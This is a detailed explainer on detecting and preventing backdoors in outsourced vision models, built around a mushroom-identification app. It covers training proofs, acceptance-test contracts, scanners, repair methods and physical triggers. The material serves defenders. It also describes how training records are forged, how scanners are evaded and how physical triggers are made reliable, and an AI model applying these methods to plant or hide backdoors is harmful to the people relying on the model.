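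The answers are self-reports from 2023, and participants could report only the kinds of access they knew about. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, supports the general pattern but gives no percentages. It states that organisations that get models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or nothing of the training data and process.

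### Dividing the work

A client can hire one firm to collect and label the images and another to train the model. Either firm could still plant a backdoor alone, the first by poisoning the data before handing it over and the second by adding poisoned copies later. But the client now has a dataset the training firm didn't make, so it can have a mycologist check the labels before training starts and can pay for the comparison model that the MushroomAI Manager lacked.

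Neither firm should supply the test set, and the trainer should never see it. A client that rents computing should therefore run the acceptance test on its own machines, because a provider that can read the test images could adjust the model to do well on them.

The client could also have the trainer's staff work on the client's computers. Only the client would then keep the images, the labels, the code and every saved version of the model. Ruth could still write malicious code, but her changes would leave a record that she can't delete, and someone else could rerun the training. This arrangement gives the client the most control, but it requires hardware and a person who can read the logs, and clients often outsource because they lack these.

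### What a signature can show

A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one label in the file changes. A digital signature adds a named party who vouches for the file. Smith and Ingram recommend checking a hash or signature before using a downloaded model.

This helps against an outsider who replaces the model in storage or in transit, unless the same stolen password also gives access to the signing key. It does nothing against Ruth, because the backdoored model really is her firm's product and the firm would sign it.

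Fingerprints of the training data are more useful against Ruth. If the firm has to hand over a fingerprint of the dataset on the day training starts, it can't later show the mycologist a different dataset without someone noticing. But Ruth could still register the clean dataset and train on the poisoned one, because separate signatures on a dataset and a model don't show that the model was trained on that dataset.

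### Proving how a model was trained

Several methods are meant to close this gap. They differ in what the trainer has to record, how much of the work somebody repeats, and whom the client has to trust.

#### Repeating part of the work

*Proof-of-learning*, which takes its name from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), asks the trainer to save the weights at regular intervals and to record which images it used in between. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the next k training steps, and compares the result, W′, with the trainer's next saved version, W. The section passes if

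d(W, W′) < δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero, because graphics processors don't repeat long calculations exactly.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forger can hide false steps within this tolerance. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes in the weights, and a forger who knows this can influence which ones get checked. The forged records passed and took less computation to make than honest training. Ruth could in principle train a backdoored detector and then forge a clean training record for it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

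One response is to remove the noise, so that honest results match and the tolerance can shrink. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) does this, but the audit has to repeat all the work. In one comparison, it took 13.5 seconds, against 11 for the training itself.

Another defence is to take random choices away from the trainer. Models train on small batches of images, and a forger can search a vast number of possible batches for one that imitates a poisoned step. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes drawing the batches with public random numbers that anyone can check. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, the forger can then choose from only 391 batches in each pass through the data.

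#### Comparing several providers

In Jia and colleagues' method, the client sends some sections of the training to several providers at once. Honest providers start from the same weights and data, so their results should differ only a little. A provider that is also teaching the model a backdoor should return a noticeably different model. The client compares how the returned models behave, because an attacker can make the weights look similar.

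In the main experiment, eight of 16 simulated providers were malicious, each with a different backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It also worked with as few as three providers. The client doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

The cost depends on how much of the training the client repeats. One example divides a training run into 45 sections of 2,000 steps. If the client has two extra providers repeat nine randomly chosen sections, it pays for 40% more training. An attacker who needs to tamper with only one section has a 20% chance of choosing one that is checked. One who must tamper with ten, because the model would otherwise forget the backdoor, has about a 92% chance of hitting at least one checked section. Repeating every section would catch both attackers but triple the cost of training.

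The method assumes that the malicious providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. The client must also be able to give the training job to any provider, so the method suits rented computing but not a contract like BadMushroom's.

*PoTS* (2025) describes a related check for language models, in which an auditor verifies individual training steps for less than the cost of retraining.

#### Cryptographic proof

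A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data. The trainer first commits to the data and starting weights with fingerprints, so it can't change them later. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

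Producing the proof is the slow part, because it has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours.

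Vision models are often far smaller. *zkDL* (2023) reports proof times of less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving all 90,000 updates in Jia's example would take up to 25 hours. That could be acceptable for a safety-critical model, but the test network had only eight layers, and a modern detector is more complicated.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that some services reduce the work by proving only randomly chosen steps. It also notes that these proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, which is a commercial obstacle because a training firm may regard its procedure as a trade secret.

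*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a different kind of proof with a similar name. It lets a trainer prove that a language model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor has chosen. This takes less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of training. For a client that has the model and can run it, the proof adds little to an ordinary acceptance test, which a backdoored model can pass.

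#### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs next to the training program. It takes a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, adds it to a signed chain, and repeats some of the updates to check them. In tests on language models of up to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most a factor of 1.19.

The method has low overhead, but it assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the recording software, which the trainer receives in scrambled form and runs on its own machine. Specialised chips that run programs in a sealed area are also fast, but the client has to trust the chip maker.

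The client's checks also depend on what the trainer discloses. With the training data and the weights, the client can check which samples were used to train the model and which were not. With only the weights, it can check that its test images were not in the training data. If it can only query the model, it cannot certify anything with this method.

#### What a valid proof leaves open

All methods that check training steps compare the work with a declared dataset. This is enough if the client supplied the data, because the images Ruth added would not be in the declared set. But if BadMushroom's team prepared the data, the poisoned images are part of the declared set, so an honest training run produces a backdoored model with a valid proof. Comparing providers also fails, because every honest provider's model would learn the same backdoor and the results would agree.

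A client in the first row of the matrix should therefore spend on checking labels before it pays for any proof. Once it has a dataset it trusts, a proof can tie the delivered model to that dataset.

### What official advice asks of clients

Reese and colleagues recommend that any organisation deploying AI in a critical role have models tested before use, either by a dedicated "red team", which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, or by a certification body. They also recommend combining careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs, ordinary cybersecurity, and monitoring for odd behaviour after launch. They add that no single organisation can fully vet all the public datasets and models it relies on.

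A small app company won't have a red team, so certification or a shared testing service is more realistic for it. The report's warning about repairs applies to clients of any size, because nobody can yet be sure of removing a known backdoor completely without harming the model. A contract should therefore let the client reject a suspect model and recover its money, since the trainer may not be able to keep a promise to fix it.

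Smith and Ingram, of the US national laboratory Sandia, give shorter and more practical advice on downloaded models. Besides checksums and signatures, they recommend using reputable sources, auditing third-party contributions, scanning for backdoors and malicious code, and trying a model in an isolated environment first. They also advise turning on the "safe load" settings in many AI libraries, which stop a model file from running hidden code.

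A client can follow most of this after the model arrives. But to check where the model came from, the client needs records that the trainer must keep during the work. The client also has to negotiate the right to see those records before signing the contract.

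## What a client can test when the model is delivered

A client that never negotiated access to the training records has only the delivered model, its own images and the days before launch. It can run the model on those images and, if the trainer has provided readable weights, inspect the weights too.

### Why clean images rarely reveal a backdoor

If a trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary images, a 500-image test has about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.99999^500) of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the client would need about 300,000 images. If a 500-image test does include one triggered image, that image changes accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A model that is right 90% of the time makes about 50 other mistakes on the same test, so the client has no reason to investigate that one in particular.

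Testers can add their own marks to the images, but they have to guess the right one. According to the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, the programme's staff planted some triggers that worked on only one class of traffic sign, some that worked only at a particular spot on the sign, and some that worked only in one colour. They also trained the models on correctly labelled images with the trigger on other classes, which taught the models to ignore it there. A few triggers tinted the whole picture instead of marking the sign. A tester who tries ten shapes in ten colours at nine positions on five mushroom species has 4,500 combinations to test, and the right shape may not be among the ten.

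### What scores for each class can add

A backdoor can have side effects on clean images, and those are easier to find. In the mushroom experiment, precision for *Russula delica* was 77.7% with the honest detector and 64.2% with the backdoored one. Whether a client could tell such a fall from bad luck depends on n, the number of boxes each detector draws with that label. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

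SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two precisions. The last column below gives the approximate chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, between two equally good detectors.

| Detections per model | Standard error, in points | Gap of 13.5 points, in standard errors | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 3% |
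| 200 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.3% |

The client learns very little from 30 detections, but 200 provide good evidence that the two detectors differ. The calculation assumes that every box is independent, which is not true of boxes in the same photograph, so the client should spread its test over many photographs.

The client should also decide in advance which classes matter. If it compares precision and recall for five species, it makes ten comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

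These tests all require a trustworthy detector for comparison. The client can't safely use one from the trainer, who could supply a deliberately poor baseline to make the backdoored model look good.

A fixed minimum can partly replace the baseline, but it will reject some good detectors and accept some bad ones. Suppose the contract requires a precision of 75% and the test produces 100 detections. A detector whose true precision is 77.7% will fail by chance about 22% of the time, while one at 64.2% will pass about 2% of the time. With 30 detections, these rates rise to about 36% and 11%. A client that can't collect enough photographs of a rare species will either reject many good detectors from honest suppliers or set the minimum too low to exclude bad ones.

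A more careful attacker may leave no fall to measure, so the client also needs methods that look for the backdoor itself.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any images. The examiner needs the delivered weights and, in most versions, a collection of similar models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, the examiner computes summary statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights. Many versions add singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The examiner then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to distinguish the backdoored models in the collection from the clean ones. Given the statistics for the client's model, the classifier returns a probability that the model is backdoored.

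A simpler test, from a team at the University of California San Diego, shows why a backdoor might leave a mark in the weights at all. The last layer of a classifier usually has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of image to the target class, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than its neighbours, and large positive weights build up in its row. The examiner adds up each row and checks for an outlier. Say the sums for five classes are 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 7.9. Dixon's Q, a standard outlier test, divides the gap next to the extreme value by the whole range:

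Q = (7.9 − 3.3) / (7.9 − 2.8) ≈ 0.90

The usual cut-off for five values is about 0.71, so the last class is worth inspecting further. But the test looks for triggers that work on every class. BadMushroom's trigger has to redirect only death caps, so it may produce a much weaker signal.

The units within a layer also have no natural order, so two models can behave identically with their weights in different positions. This causes errors in a classifier that compares them position by position. One TrojAI team sorted the weights by size first, which raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on models trained from scratch to recognise German traffic signs. AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On some models fine-tuned from public ones, the weights were already lined up and sorting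 them lost useful information. The AUC for one architecture fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

Weight analysis is generally easier on a fine-tuned model, because an examiner can subtract the weights of the public model it started from and study only what changed. A client should therefore ask the trainer which model that was.

Backdoors are harder to detect in large models because, when a model has far more capacity than its task needs, the changes that make up a backdoor can be small and spread over many layers. The method also needs a suitable collection of models, which a client buying one mushroom detector won't have. It outputs only a score, so a client that rejects a delivery because it scored 0.8 can't show the trainer or a court what the backdoor does.

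### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The examiner needs the model's weights and a few clean images of each class. The first step is to choose a pair of classes, such as death caps and *Russula delica*, where the detector might label the first as the second.

1. The examiner adds a patch of random colours to the death cap photographs and runs the model.
2. Using the weights, the examiner calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the score for *Russula delica*.
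3. The examiner changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, while penalising large patches, and repeats this many times.
4. The result is a candidate trigger, with its size and the share of photographs on which it works.
5. The examiner does the same for other pairs and looks for one that needs a suspiciously small patch.

Almost any model will give the wrong answer if a patch covers enough of the picture, but a backdoor should let a much smaller patch change the answer from one particular class to another. A client can look for a backdoor by estimating the smallest patch that produces each wrong answer and checking whether any is unusually small. *Neural Cleanse*, an early version of this method, compares these sizes between classes.

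The number of pairs grows quickly, from 20 for five classes to 6,320 for 80. K-Arm, a scanner from one of the TrojAI teams, saves time by concentrating on the labels whose patches are shrinking fastest. It adds some randomness to the choice so that it can return to labels whose patches shrink slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier scanners.

Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that the client can check by adding it to photographs the examiner has never used and counting how often the model's answer changes.

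The search works best when the trigger is small and looks nearly the same in every image. It can fail when the trigger resembles ordinary features of the image, or when several triggers lead to the same wrong label. Some newer scanners also search for tints and other changes that a patch can't represent. Attacks can also be designed to evade scanners. One TrojAI team built GRASP, which changes how sharply the model's output varies around triggered images, and it got past scanners that rely on step 2.

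Backdoors that need a physical trigger may be harder to hide. According to a team at Indiana University, a backdoor's detectability is determined by how far the backdoored model's task departs from the clean model's. That distance grows with the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, including slightly altered versions of the trigger. A physical mark has to work from several angles and in different light, so its backdoor should be easier to detect than one whose trigger works only in an edited file. This comparison is an inference from the team's theory, as their analysis did not involve cameras.

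### Why object detectors are harder to inspect

Most early backdoor scanners were for classifiers. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) still names only a few attempts to find backdoors in object detectors, and notes that the several stages of a detector give an attacker more places to hide a backdoor.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains why the search is so large. A trigger in a classifier can only change the label, but in a detector it can also make an object disappear, create one that isn't there, or move a box away from its object. The trigger may work only on the object, or only somewhere else in the picture. SSD, a common detector, proposes 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and keeps about eight on average. Each box is either kept or discarded, so a small change to the patch often leaves the final output unchanged and gives the examiner no hint about how to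 adjust the patch next.

Their scanner narrows the search by first picking out the pairs of classes that look most likely to be under attack. It places trial patches only near existing objects, since a trigger far from its target rarely has a consistent effect. It also works with the candidate boxes before the detector filters them. At that stage, a box that seems to move is two changes of label: the original box becomes "background", and a neighbouring box stops being "background". The scanner can therefore treat a moved box like any other wrong label. Finally, it checks whether the candidate trigger works often enough, and with enough confidence, to count as a backdoor.

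In TrojAI's harder round on object detectors, this scanner reached an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next best entry. It took 430.8 seconds per model. According to Reese and colleagues, older scanners built for classifiers needed about 50 hours.

These results are partly dated, since the models tested included SSD and Faster R-CNN, the old design that Gu and colleagues attacked in 2017. Cheng and colleagues assume that the trigger is a small patch and that the client has the weights and about 20 clean images per class. The small-patch assumption may not hold for BadMushroom, whose mark blends into the mushroom. The scanner searches only for solid polygons, and nobody seems to have tried it on a mark that blends in this way.

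### How the TrojAI programme tested the scanners

Researchers who test their own scanner on their own backdoors can tune one to the other, perhaps without meaning to. TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019, was set up to prevent this. The standards institute NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, they published some of the models for the teams to practise on and kept the others secret. The teams sent in their scanners as sealed software packages. NIST ran these on the secret models, using machines with no network connection, so no team could examine the test models by hand.

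Teams could submit about twice a day, and they learned something about the secret models from each score. NIST therefore held back another set of models to check whether a scanner had improved in general or only on the models it had already been scored on.

The table gives the best AUC in the final report for each method on each vision round. A dash means the report's chapter on weight analysis has no result for that round.

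| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

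Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table supports this for the last round but not for September 2022, when weight analysis did much better. Using trigger inversion also doesn't guarantee a good score, as another team's version scored 0.61 in February 2021, when the best score was 0.93.

The two object-detection rounds are the most useful comparison for a client. One form of weight analysis, which selects the thousand most informative weights and fits a simple classifier to them, scored 0.96 in August 2022. Six months later, no version of it scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. The task was the same in both rounds, but the earlier round used two architectures and one set of images, while the later one mixed several sets of images. Cheng and colleagues think the uniformity of the earlier round favoured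 methods that learn from a collection of models. A client's detector is likely to differ from the models in any such collection.

Methods transferred even less well between fields. The teams had to do substantial work to adapt an image scanner to language models, although the general idea stayed the same. From a scanner's published score, a client can conclude only that it works on models like the ones in the test.

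#### From a score to a decision

Half the models in the tests had backdoors, but the share among commercial deliveries is presumably far smaller, so an alarm on a delivered model is less likely to be correct. Suppose that one delivery in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner with an AUC of about 0.93 catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones. Those detection rates are roughly what to expect if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

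Among 2,000 delivered models, 20 would be backdoored. The scanner would flag 17 of these, along with 297 of the 1,980 clean ones. A flagged model would therefore have only about a 5% chance of being backdoored, which is about five times the chance before the scan. That is enough to justify examining the model again, but not accusing the supplier. Of the 1,686 models that passed, three would have backdoors.

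### Flaws that nobody planted

Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit this much as they would exploit a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". They were a persistent problem in the tests, even though the staff trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, partly to keep ordinary errors from looking like backdoors. A commercial model trained less carefully may cause more false alarms.

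A scanner called Ex-Ray tries to separate the two kinds. When another scanner finds a patch that turns class A into class B, Ex-Ray works out which internal features distinguish ordinary images of A from ordinary images of B. If the patch mostly changes those features, it is probably a strong natural feature of B. An example would be a patch that made a death cap look like *Russula delica* by imitating the Russula's white cap. If the patch works through features that have little to do with either class, a planted trigger is more likely. Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of one scanner by 17–41% and of another by 25%.

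Backdoored object detectors are especially hard to tell from clean ones. Even in an honestly trained detector, an examiner can often find a patch that works more than half the time. A reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50–70% of the time, because the model responds fully only to the exact original. These ranges overlap, so the success rate alone can't show whether a detector has a backdoor, and Cheng and colleagues also use the detector's confidence in each box.

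If a small mark reliably makes the model classify a death cap as an edible species, the app is unsafe, whether BadMushroom planted the weakness or the model learned it from the photographs. If the contract lets the client reject the model on those grounds, the client doesn't have to prove that the weakness was deliberate.

### Repairing a backdoored model

In its later years, TrojAI also tested ways to repair models. It scored them by "fidelity":

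fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

where S is the attack success rate, A is accuracy on clean data, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 86%. Fidelity is (0.90/0.95) × (0.86/0.90), or about 0.91. That sounds good, but the trigger still works one time in 20.

On image classifiers, a simple repair that deletes some of the weights had a fidelity of 0.52. It also left the clean models in the test with only 51% accuracy, a serious loss for a client that repairs every model as a precaution without scanning any. The best method in the same comparison left clean models with 98% accuracy. Its fidelity was 0.97 according to the results table, though the text gives 0.94.

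The better method uses a second network, trained on 288 other models, to compare the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and correct it where needed. The original weights don't change, so the backdoor remains. A client that uses this kind of repair has to keep the second network running for as long as it uses the model, and has to trust whoever built that network.

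Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and neither repair changes that conclusion. A client whose scan finds a trigger is therefore safer rejecting the model than trying to repair it.

### Backdoors that no inspection would find

Better scanners may not be enough to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will detect. The paper gives two results, each for a different kind of client trying to detect the backdoor.

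One construction applies when the client can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer can backdoor any model using a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. Roughly speaking, the model checks whether an input carries a valid signature and behaves normally if it doesn't. To find a triggered input without the key, the client would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible.

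The other result covers a client that has everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It holds for particular algorithms that compute many randomly chosen properties of the input, called random features, and learn from those. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the labels wouldn't help this client, and neither would a proof of training that let the trainer choose the random numbers.

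For outsourced training, this rules out any general promise that a test can certify a model as free of backdoors. Some backdoors can still be detected. Ruth poisons images with a yellow square and uses no cryptography, and scanners caught many attacks like hers in the TrojAI tests. The full-access result also concerns particular algorithms, not the large detectors that clients usually buy, although *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* has since extended the idea to deep networks.

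The signature version also seems poorly suited to attacks through a camera, because a signature depends on exact values that a photograph of a sticker never reproduces. It would better suit an attacker who can upload a chosen file, for instance to a service that checks identity documents, than one who marks a mushroom and waits for a stranger to photograph it.

#### A reply for poisoned labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that if a backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training data, the rule for recognising its trigger can't be both easy to plant and impossible to recover. To plant the backdoor, the trainer needs a procedure that teaches a model this rule from labelled examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

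The argument covers only poisoned labels, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 results. It also addresses only working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The experiments were on four language models.

The main obstacle for a client is getting labelled examples. If BadMushroom's team used 500 marked death caps, an investigator may need a similar number of images, each labelled as triggering the backdoor or not. At delivery, the client has no images that it knows trigger the backdoor. The result is more useful after an incident, if the app has kept its users' photographs.

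A defender might also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it first, and Reese and colleagues cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others as evidence for this. The limits on detection would then matter less, but the repairs that TrojAI tested don't yet give assurance that a backdoor has been neutralised.

### An acceptance test for the contract

A client could stop a trainer from trying out the acceptance test in advance by withholding parts of it, as with NIST's secret test models. The contract can state what the client will measure and what counts as a failure without revealing the test images, the choice of scanner or its settings. It should also limit resubmissions, perhaps to one, and require new images for the second attempt, because the trainer can learn from each failed test.

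The clauses below are written for the mushroom app. The numbers are suggestions that a client would have to adjust to its own product.

| Contract clause | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer delivers readable weights and a full description of the network, which the client compares with the agreed architecture | Extra parts that detect a trigger, and unexplained changes to a published design | A backdoor in the weights alone |
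| The client tests the exact version that users will get, after any compression | A backdoor that compression activates | Whatever the other tests miss |
| Minimum precision and recall for each species, with at least 200 detections of each on photographs the trainer has never seen | Poor training, and clumsy poisoning like that in the mushroom experiment | A backdoor with no side effects |
| No more than an agreed number of edible labels on 300 photographs of unmarked death caps | The most dangerous ordinary mistakes | Anything that needs the trigger |
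| No unexplained fall in any species compared with a model that someone else trained for the client | Side effects too small for a fixed minimum to catch | Poisoned data that both trainers used |
| The client adds stickers, dirt, leaves and tints to the photographs, and the labels stay the same | Crude triggers, accidental activation and some natural weaknesses | A trigger that needs one particular shape, colour and place |
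| An examiner whom the client chooses runs trigger inversion on every change from a deadly species to an edible one | Small patches, planted or natural | Marks that blend in, and attacks designed to evade the scanner |
| The examiner compares the weights with the declared starting model, or with similar models if there are any | Changes typical of known attacks | Unfamiliar or very large models, and cryptographic backdoors |

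With two poisonous species and three edible ones, only six of the 20 possible label changes could lead someone to eat a deadly mushroom, so the examiner can spend most of the time on those. In the fourth row, a result of no edible labels would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Few untampered detectors are likely to meet that standard, so a client that insists on it may be unable to launch a product.

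The first row matters because a client can't analyse the detector's weights or run trigger inversion in its usual form if the trainer offers the detector only as an online service or in a locked file. Reese and colleagues consider the architecture check fairly straightforward, because most models follow well-known published designs and any departure needs an explanation.

The contract also has to state what happens after a failure. A high suspicion score from weight analysis should lead to a second examination at the client's expense, because most of these alarms will be false. If the examiner can reproduce a mark that makes the model classify death caps as an edible species in new photographs, that should be grounds for rejection, whatever the cause. Any repaired version from the trainer should go through every test again.

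If the model passes, the examiner's certificate should list the kinds of trigger the search covered, such as patches up to a certain size on each deadly species. The client then knows which kinds are left to catch by monitoring the model in use. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an attempt to detect triggered images as they arrive.

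## From delivery to harm: setting off a backdoor in the physical world

A backdoored detector that has passed its acceptance test and gone into use harms no one until its trigger appears in front of a camera. If the trigger is a sticker or a mark, someone has to put it in the camera's view. The mushroom scenario left out this persona, the Placer. In many published attacks, researchers paste the trigger into image files, so no camera is involved.

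A trainer could describe a blue square over the phone, but an accomplice would probably need a picture or a sample to copy a mark that blends into a mushroom. Reaching the scene may be easy, as with a stop sign on a public road, or very hard, as with a mushroom that a particular stranger will pick. The trigger then has to show up clearly enough in the camera's image to work. It looks smaller from further away, its shape changes with the viewing angle and its colour with the light, and the camera's software may blur or compress it.

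### Wrong labels, vanished objects and invented ones

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual list of detector backdoors to a 2022 paper, *BadDet*. The listed backdoors make a detector mislabel an object, miss it, report one that isn't there, or change the label of every object in the picture. The examples below show how much the effect matters in different products.

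| Effect | Traffic | Surveillance | Mushroom app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The car reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign | The system takes an intruder for an animal and raises no alarm | The app calls a deadly species edible |
| Vanished object | The car misses a sign or a pedestrian | A person walks past unrecorded | The app finds nothing, and the user takes another photograph |
| Invented object | The car brakes for nothing | Guards get false alarms and start to ignore them | The app names a species in a patch of leaves |

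Making objects vanish from a detector's output is especially dangerous in traffic and surveillance because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. In a mushroom-identification app, a wrong label is worse than a blank result. One backdoor can also have several effects. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), the attack in *Detector Collapse* (2024) can cause wrong labels, vanished objects and invented ones across a whole scene.

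A detector can draw two boxes around the same sign, so a wrong label can appear alongside the right one. Earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the wrong label appeared, so Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the right label remained. In their test of the older BadDet attack on Faster R-CNN, real signs with the trigger got the wrong label 94% of the time but also kept the right one 99% of the time. A car that stops whenever any box is labelled "stop sign" would usually still stop.

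### From edited images to real signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors trained with computer-drawn triggers carried over poorly to real traffic signs, so they changed the training to imitate physical conditions more closely. In one demonstration, the detector reads a real give-way sign as a 110 km/h sign. In others, it fails to detect stop signs.

*Detector Collapse* reports a similar problem with fixed patterns. The researchers filmed triggers from 1 to 5 metres away, at angles from 15° to 165°, and took 100 frames for each combination. Success fell significantly as the distance and angle changed. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already criticised earlier attacks for working mainly on digital images.

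Size is one likely reason. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor with a trigger 50 pixels wide, then resized the trigger in edited test images. The attack worked 87% of the time at the original size, about 70% at twice the original width and less than 10% at a fifth of the original width. An object looks about a fifth as wide in a picture when it is five times as far away.

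Some backdoors trained on edited images do work with physical triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes an attack in which real traffic cones set off a detector whose training images had contained only edited ones. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note is another example, though they published only one photograph of it.

BadDet+ was an attempt to make the effect more reliable. Its attacker controls the whole training process, as Ruth does, because Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoned data alone often gave a weak backdoor. They trained four kinds of detector on edited photographs of traffic signs, with a blue square as the trigger. They tested the detectors on other edited photographs and on Doan's photographs of real signs with a physical trigger. The table gives the results in per cent.

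| Detector | Sign vanishes, edited | Sign vanishes, real | Same, best earlier published attack | Wrong label, edited | Wrong label, real | Right label remains, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 59.6 | 15.4 | 96.4 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 62.0 | 7.7 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 26.8 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 85.2 | 54.9 | 95.7 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 92.0 | 67.7 | 30.9 |

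The new attack makes detectors miss real signs far more often than earlier attacks did, but its success rate is still 13 to 34 percentage points lower on real signs than on edited ones. It isn't better in every case, as the older BadDet attack made YOLOv5 mislabel real signs 82.1% of the time.

Dunnett and colleagues describe the effect on clean images as small. This is fair for three of the detectors, but the mAP of the DINO version that makes signs vanish fell from 59.3 to 53.2. A client who could compare it with a model without the backdoor would probably notice a drop of six points.

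These rates are for single pictures, whereas a car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches. Suppose the car needs only one good view to register the sign, and the trigger hides the sign in 60% of views. If ten views were independent, the car would miss the sign only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). Views a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so the real figure is between 0.6% and 60%. A mushroom app may get only one photograph, in which case the single-picture rate applies.

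### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker can also train a detector to respond to something people already wear or carry. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects and used them to attack face recognition. The attacks generally worked, but earrings failed as a trigger.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) tests T-shirts and hats that make a detector miss a nearby person, using about 11,800 real images and video frames. When the attacker had supplied the data or the trained model, the attack worked in all or nearly all frames of most videos. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN were harder to attack through the data alone, which fits what Dunnett and colleagues found.

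Thermal cameras have the same weakness. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, 2024) reports success rates of up to 98.38% for temperature-based triggers at a traffic intersection and in a car park.

#### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the position of two objects as the trigger. When a person holds an umbrella overhead, the detector either labels the person as a stop sign or doesn't report them. The attacker changes only the labels of existing photographs, so a labelling firm could carry out the attack.

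The researchers tested two YOLO detectors on nine phone videos. Six of these varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, from 1 to 17 metres. Average success was at least 98.8%, and the worst result for any video was 95.7%. In the other three, the umbrella moved around, and average success was between 95.4% and 98.0%.

These results come from a real camera and are much better than those for the blue square, but the test was small. The videos total less than five minutes (17,100 frames at 60 frames per second), and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The three videos with a moving umbrella show only two people and two umbrellas.

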